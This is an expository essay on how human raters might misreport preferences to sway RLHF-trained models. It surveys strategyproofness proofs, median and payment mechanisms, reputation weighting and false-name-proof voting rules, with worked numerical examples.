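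Comparisons between whole answers rarely fit on a single scale. Suppose five raters judge every pairing of answers A, B and C. From best to worst, three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Honest votes give A eight wins, B seven and C none. If the two who favour B dishonestly vote for C over A, A drops to six wins and B comes first with seven.

This way of counting wins is called the Borda count. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count when every pair receives the same number of votes. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to this hidden Borda count as a reason for raters to misreport.

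### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem for models trained on several people's comparisons. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's traits, such as detail or warmth, and that a rater who lies chooses as if the weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if lying never gives a rater a better result on average, judged by their true weights, whatever the other raters do.

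An example from their proofs, with trait names added here for illustration, shows how a rater can gain by lying. Style A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while style B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. One rater values only detail and the other values only warmth. If both report honestly, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the developer chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The lying rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

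Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one published method, which estimates each rater's rewards separately and adds them up. In a simplified version of their case, ten raters each gain 1 from style A, and an eleventh gains 0.01 from style B. The eleventh pretends to love a trait that B has in abundance but nobody really values. If the method allows this rater to claim a value of 11 for B, B wins and the total benefit drops from 10 to 0.01.

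This depends on the honest raters using only a small part of the permitted range. If the developer rescaled everyone's preferences to the same overall strength, the false claim would count as one against ten and A would win. The proof therefore shows a risk in methods that trust the intensity raters claim, but not that one rater in a commercial project could do similar damage.

### The cost of removing every incentive to lie

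However, rescaling would not make the method strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit in the worst case.

Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite style, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and a compromise style is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise provides a total benefit of 4.95, while a dictatorship, which picks one rater's favourite, provides 1, about a fifth as much. With 40 raters, the number Ouyang and colleagues employed, a dictatorship could provide as little as 2.5% of the best possible total. These are worst cases, and raters who mostly agree would lose far less.

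To avoid this cost, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof and requires further assumptions. They call it the pessimistic median:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that would be consistent with those comparisons.
3. For each trait, take the median weight across raters, allowing each rater's weights to vary within their range.
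4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The most restrictive assumption is that the developer can adjust every trait independently. Each trait is then a separate choice on a single scale, and using the median report gives no one a reason to misreport. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the model should be as warm as possible, and if it is negative, as cold as possible. But real traits are often linked. More detail usually means longer answers, so someone who likes detail and dislikes length may have a reason to misreport one of those preferences.

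Even when the assumption holds, a rater can gain a little by lying, because the developer sees only a limited number of comparisons. Someone who would choose the warmer answer 55% of the time will choose it in fewer than half of 20 comparisons about a quarter of the time. The developer may then conclude that this person dislikes warmth. Voting for the warmer answer every time removes that risk. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the gain from misreporting is at most proportional to

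$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of traits, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model could end up behaving. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit.

The limit on how far the method can fall short of the best possible result also includes a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. To keep that term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons, which makes eight times as many in total.

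The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters give a trait a weight of −1 and 30% give it +5. The average weight is +0.8, so the trait would do more good than harm, but the median is −1 and the method removes it. Adding more raters with the same mix of views does not change this. The proof that the method approaches the best average result assumes that the median and the average converge in large groups, which is true only when opinions are spread fairly evenly around the average.

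### When ordinary training may be strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume people's rewards are weighted sums of traits. They prove that pooled training is strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the finished model will face.

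Under these conditions, the model works like picking a rater at random for each question and giving that person's preferred answer. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the model gives A about 70% of the time. A rater who prefers A can increase that share only by voting for A, which is the honest vote.

The earlier example with three answers does not contradict this. Voting for C over A did not hurt the two raters who did so, because the developer used only the top answer. A model that reproduced the votes would sometimes choose C over A, which those two raters would dislike.

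Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. If someone who mildly prefers A would normally choose it only 60% of the time, they can gain by choosing it every time. The proof also applies to a model that chooses answers in proportion to the votes. A developer who trains hard for high reward scores pushes the model towards the winning answer, which may make manipulation worthwhile again.

Picking a rater at random can also fall short of the best total result, and the loss has no upper limit if a few people feel very strongly and a large majority feels weakly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated this loss for real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, with 2,387 people making the chatbot choices. The loss was limited in all four datasets, but they assumed the choices were sincere and did not test whether anyone would lie.

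### Paying for influence

Charging for exaggeration can also discourage it. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that commission a shared model. Each group reports its size and a reward model representing its preferences. If the groups pay nothing, a group can usually gain by understating the value of its least favourite output, whatever the others report.

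Under their payment rule, each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. Suppose the choice is between models 1 and 2. One group values them at 4 and 3, and everyone else together values them at 4 and 6. Honest reports favour model 2 by 9 to 8, and the group gets 3 without paying. If the group claims that model 1 is worth 7, model 1 wins by 11 to 9. The others lose 2, so the group must pay 2, which leaves it with 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it gets by reporting honestly. If model 1 really were worth 7 to the group, paying 2 would be worthwhile.

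To set these payments, the developer must work out what model it would have produced without each group, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less computation. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during training, but then honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be a group's best strategy. Alternatively, it can cut the extra training runs short, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative payments.

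Simulations with Llama-2-7B tested the rule on two groups at a time, for example one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. Groups gained by exaggerating when there was no charge, but did best by being honest when there was one. The simulations covered only two simple kinds of lie and involved no human participants.

This arrangement could suit organisations that buy a model together. It is a poor fit for paid raters, who would have to pay their employer for influence, and in a public consultation it would favour people who can afford to pay. Ordinary raters also submit comparisons, not complete reward models. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) examines similar payments for people who give only preferences, but in resource allocation problems.

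### Adjusting influence over time

Influence itself can also serve as the reward. In the design by Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters state how likely it is that one answer will prove better than another, and the developer later learns which one did. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2$$

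where the outcome is 1 or 0, the developer averages the squared error over all the questions in that round, and α controls how quickly weights fall.

Under squared error, a rater who wants to keep as much weight as possible does best to report honestly. A rater who believes an outcome has a 60% chance has an expected error of 0.24 if they report 60%, 0.28 if they report 80%, and 0.40 if they report 100%. A cruder rule can reward misreporting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same rater then expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting honestly and 0.6 for reporting 80%.

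Hao and Duan prove that their own rule eventually performs nearly as well as the most accurate rater, but the guarantee takes effect slowly. With 50 raters and 100 rounds, it allows an average squared error up to 0.42 higher than that rater's. Someone who always answered 50% would have an error of only 0.25. If the developer updates weekly, 100 rounds take nearly two years. The 0.42 figure is a worst case, and the method did better in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

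The method also needs an outcome to check reports against. The 2026 paper applies it to questions that traffic sensors can settle afterwards, such as whether a road was congested, and acknowledges that most crowdsourced tasks have no such check. Like other forms of reputation weighting, it therefore helps little with matters of taste.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that raters care about how the final model behaves, not about their weight for its own sake. A rater with a particular target could report honestly until it came up. With 50 raters, 100 rounds and the recommended α of about 0.19, a completely false report on one of 50 questions in a round would reduce the rater's weight by at most 0.4%.

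Whether the median works also depends on what raters want. Hao and Duan (2024) assume that each rater wants their own report to be the one chosen, and conclude that raters will lie under the median. Raters who want the result to be close to their ideal have no reason to lie. The 2026 version of the paper makes a different criticism, that the median never gives the most accurate rater more influence, even when everyone is honest.

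### Guarantees for accounts and guarantees for people

These proofs assume a fixed list of raters. Honest reporting may be the best strategy for each account but not for a person who can add accounts.

Charging for influence, for instance, fails against two false accounts. Suppose the group that valued model 1 at 4 and model 2 at 3 enters twice, each time claiming that model 1 is worth 10 and model 2 is worth 0. Model 1 wins by 24 to 6. It would still win by 14 to 6 with only one of the accounts, so neither account changes the result on its own, and the group gets the model it prefers without paying anything.

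Hao and Duan's weights have a different weakness. They start at 1 and can only fall. A rater who honestly reports 60% in every round would have a weight of about 0.01 after 100 rounds. If new accounts started at 1, each would have almost a hundred times this rater's influence. Hao and Duan assume that newcomers start with less weight than established raters, but they do not show how low the starting weight must be to make replacing an account unprofitable.

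A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using additional accounts. One such rule for the 0–10 scale starts at a default, such as 5, and stays there if the reports lie on both sides of it. If every report is above 5, the result moves up to the lowest report, and if every report is below 5, it moves down to the highest. With ideals of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the result is 6. Adding a thousand false accounts that report 10 doesn't change the result, because the lowest report is still 6.

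The drawback is that the number of supporters no longer matters. If 999 people want 9 and one wants 5, the result is 5. A false-name-proof rule for two options could select an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise toss a coin, so one dissenter in a thousand would leave the result to chance. A few accounts can block a change that most people want, as they can under the group-aware consensus score that Polis uses. But under false-name-proof rules, one honest account can block it just as well, so false accounts add no power.

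Theorists usually want such rules to have other good properties. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) adds the requirement that nobody should do better by not participating. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) examines when a rule can be false-name-proof without passing over an outcome that would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The rule with a default meets that standard when the options lie along a single scale, but in other problems they form more complicated networks.

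If accounts cost money, a voting rule can give some weight to the number of votes without making false accounts profitable. Suppose an account costs $1 and winning is worth $100 to the attacker. If each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by less than one percentage point, each false account adds less than $1 in expected value, so it loses money. But the organiser has to know how much winning is worth to the attacker. If it were worth $1 million, the same accounts would be worth far more than they cost.

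### Whether raters know enough to lie

Sun and colleagues point out that a group can overstate its size without knowing anything about the others. Exaggerating on a scale requires slightly more knowledge, because a rater has to know whether the likely result is above or below the one they want. If four raters average 6 and a fifth also wants 6, an honest report keeps the average at 6, while a report of 10 raises it to 6.8. Voting for C to defeat A requires the most knowledge, because the rater has to know that A is the main rival, that C is too weak to win, and how the developer will combine the votes.

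Paid raters seldom have such knowledge. They see isolated pairs of answers and may never learn which model their choices helped to train. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its product can learn more by testing a public model before and after an update. It also has a much larger stake in the outcome than a worker who supplies a small share of the data.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing raters how the current model behaves between rounds of training, so that their choices reflect what it can do. The paper notes that this may also show them how their preferences influence the model, which a strategic rater would want to know. Strategyproof rules have an advantage because a developer can explain them openly without giving anyone a reason to lie.

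Direct evidence of strategic misreporting in preference data is scarce. Hao and Duan cite studies in which Mechanical Turk workers falsely claimed to have the required background or own a particular device. Those workers lied to get better-paid tasks, and the studies do not show that they wanted to influence the results. Hao and Duan also mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, supposedly to gain influence, but forecasters may do so because they expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine.

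The work on training methods relies on proofs, simulated reports and choices that the researchers assumed were honest. None of it documents a real rater voting against their own preference to change a model. Such a vote would look like honest disagreement. An experiment could detect such votes by assigning each participant a preference, paying them according to how well the resulting model satisfies it, and explaining the aggregation rule to only half of them.
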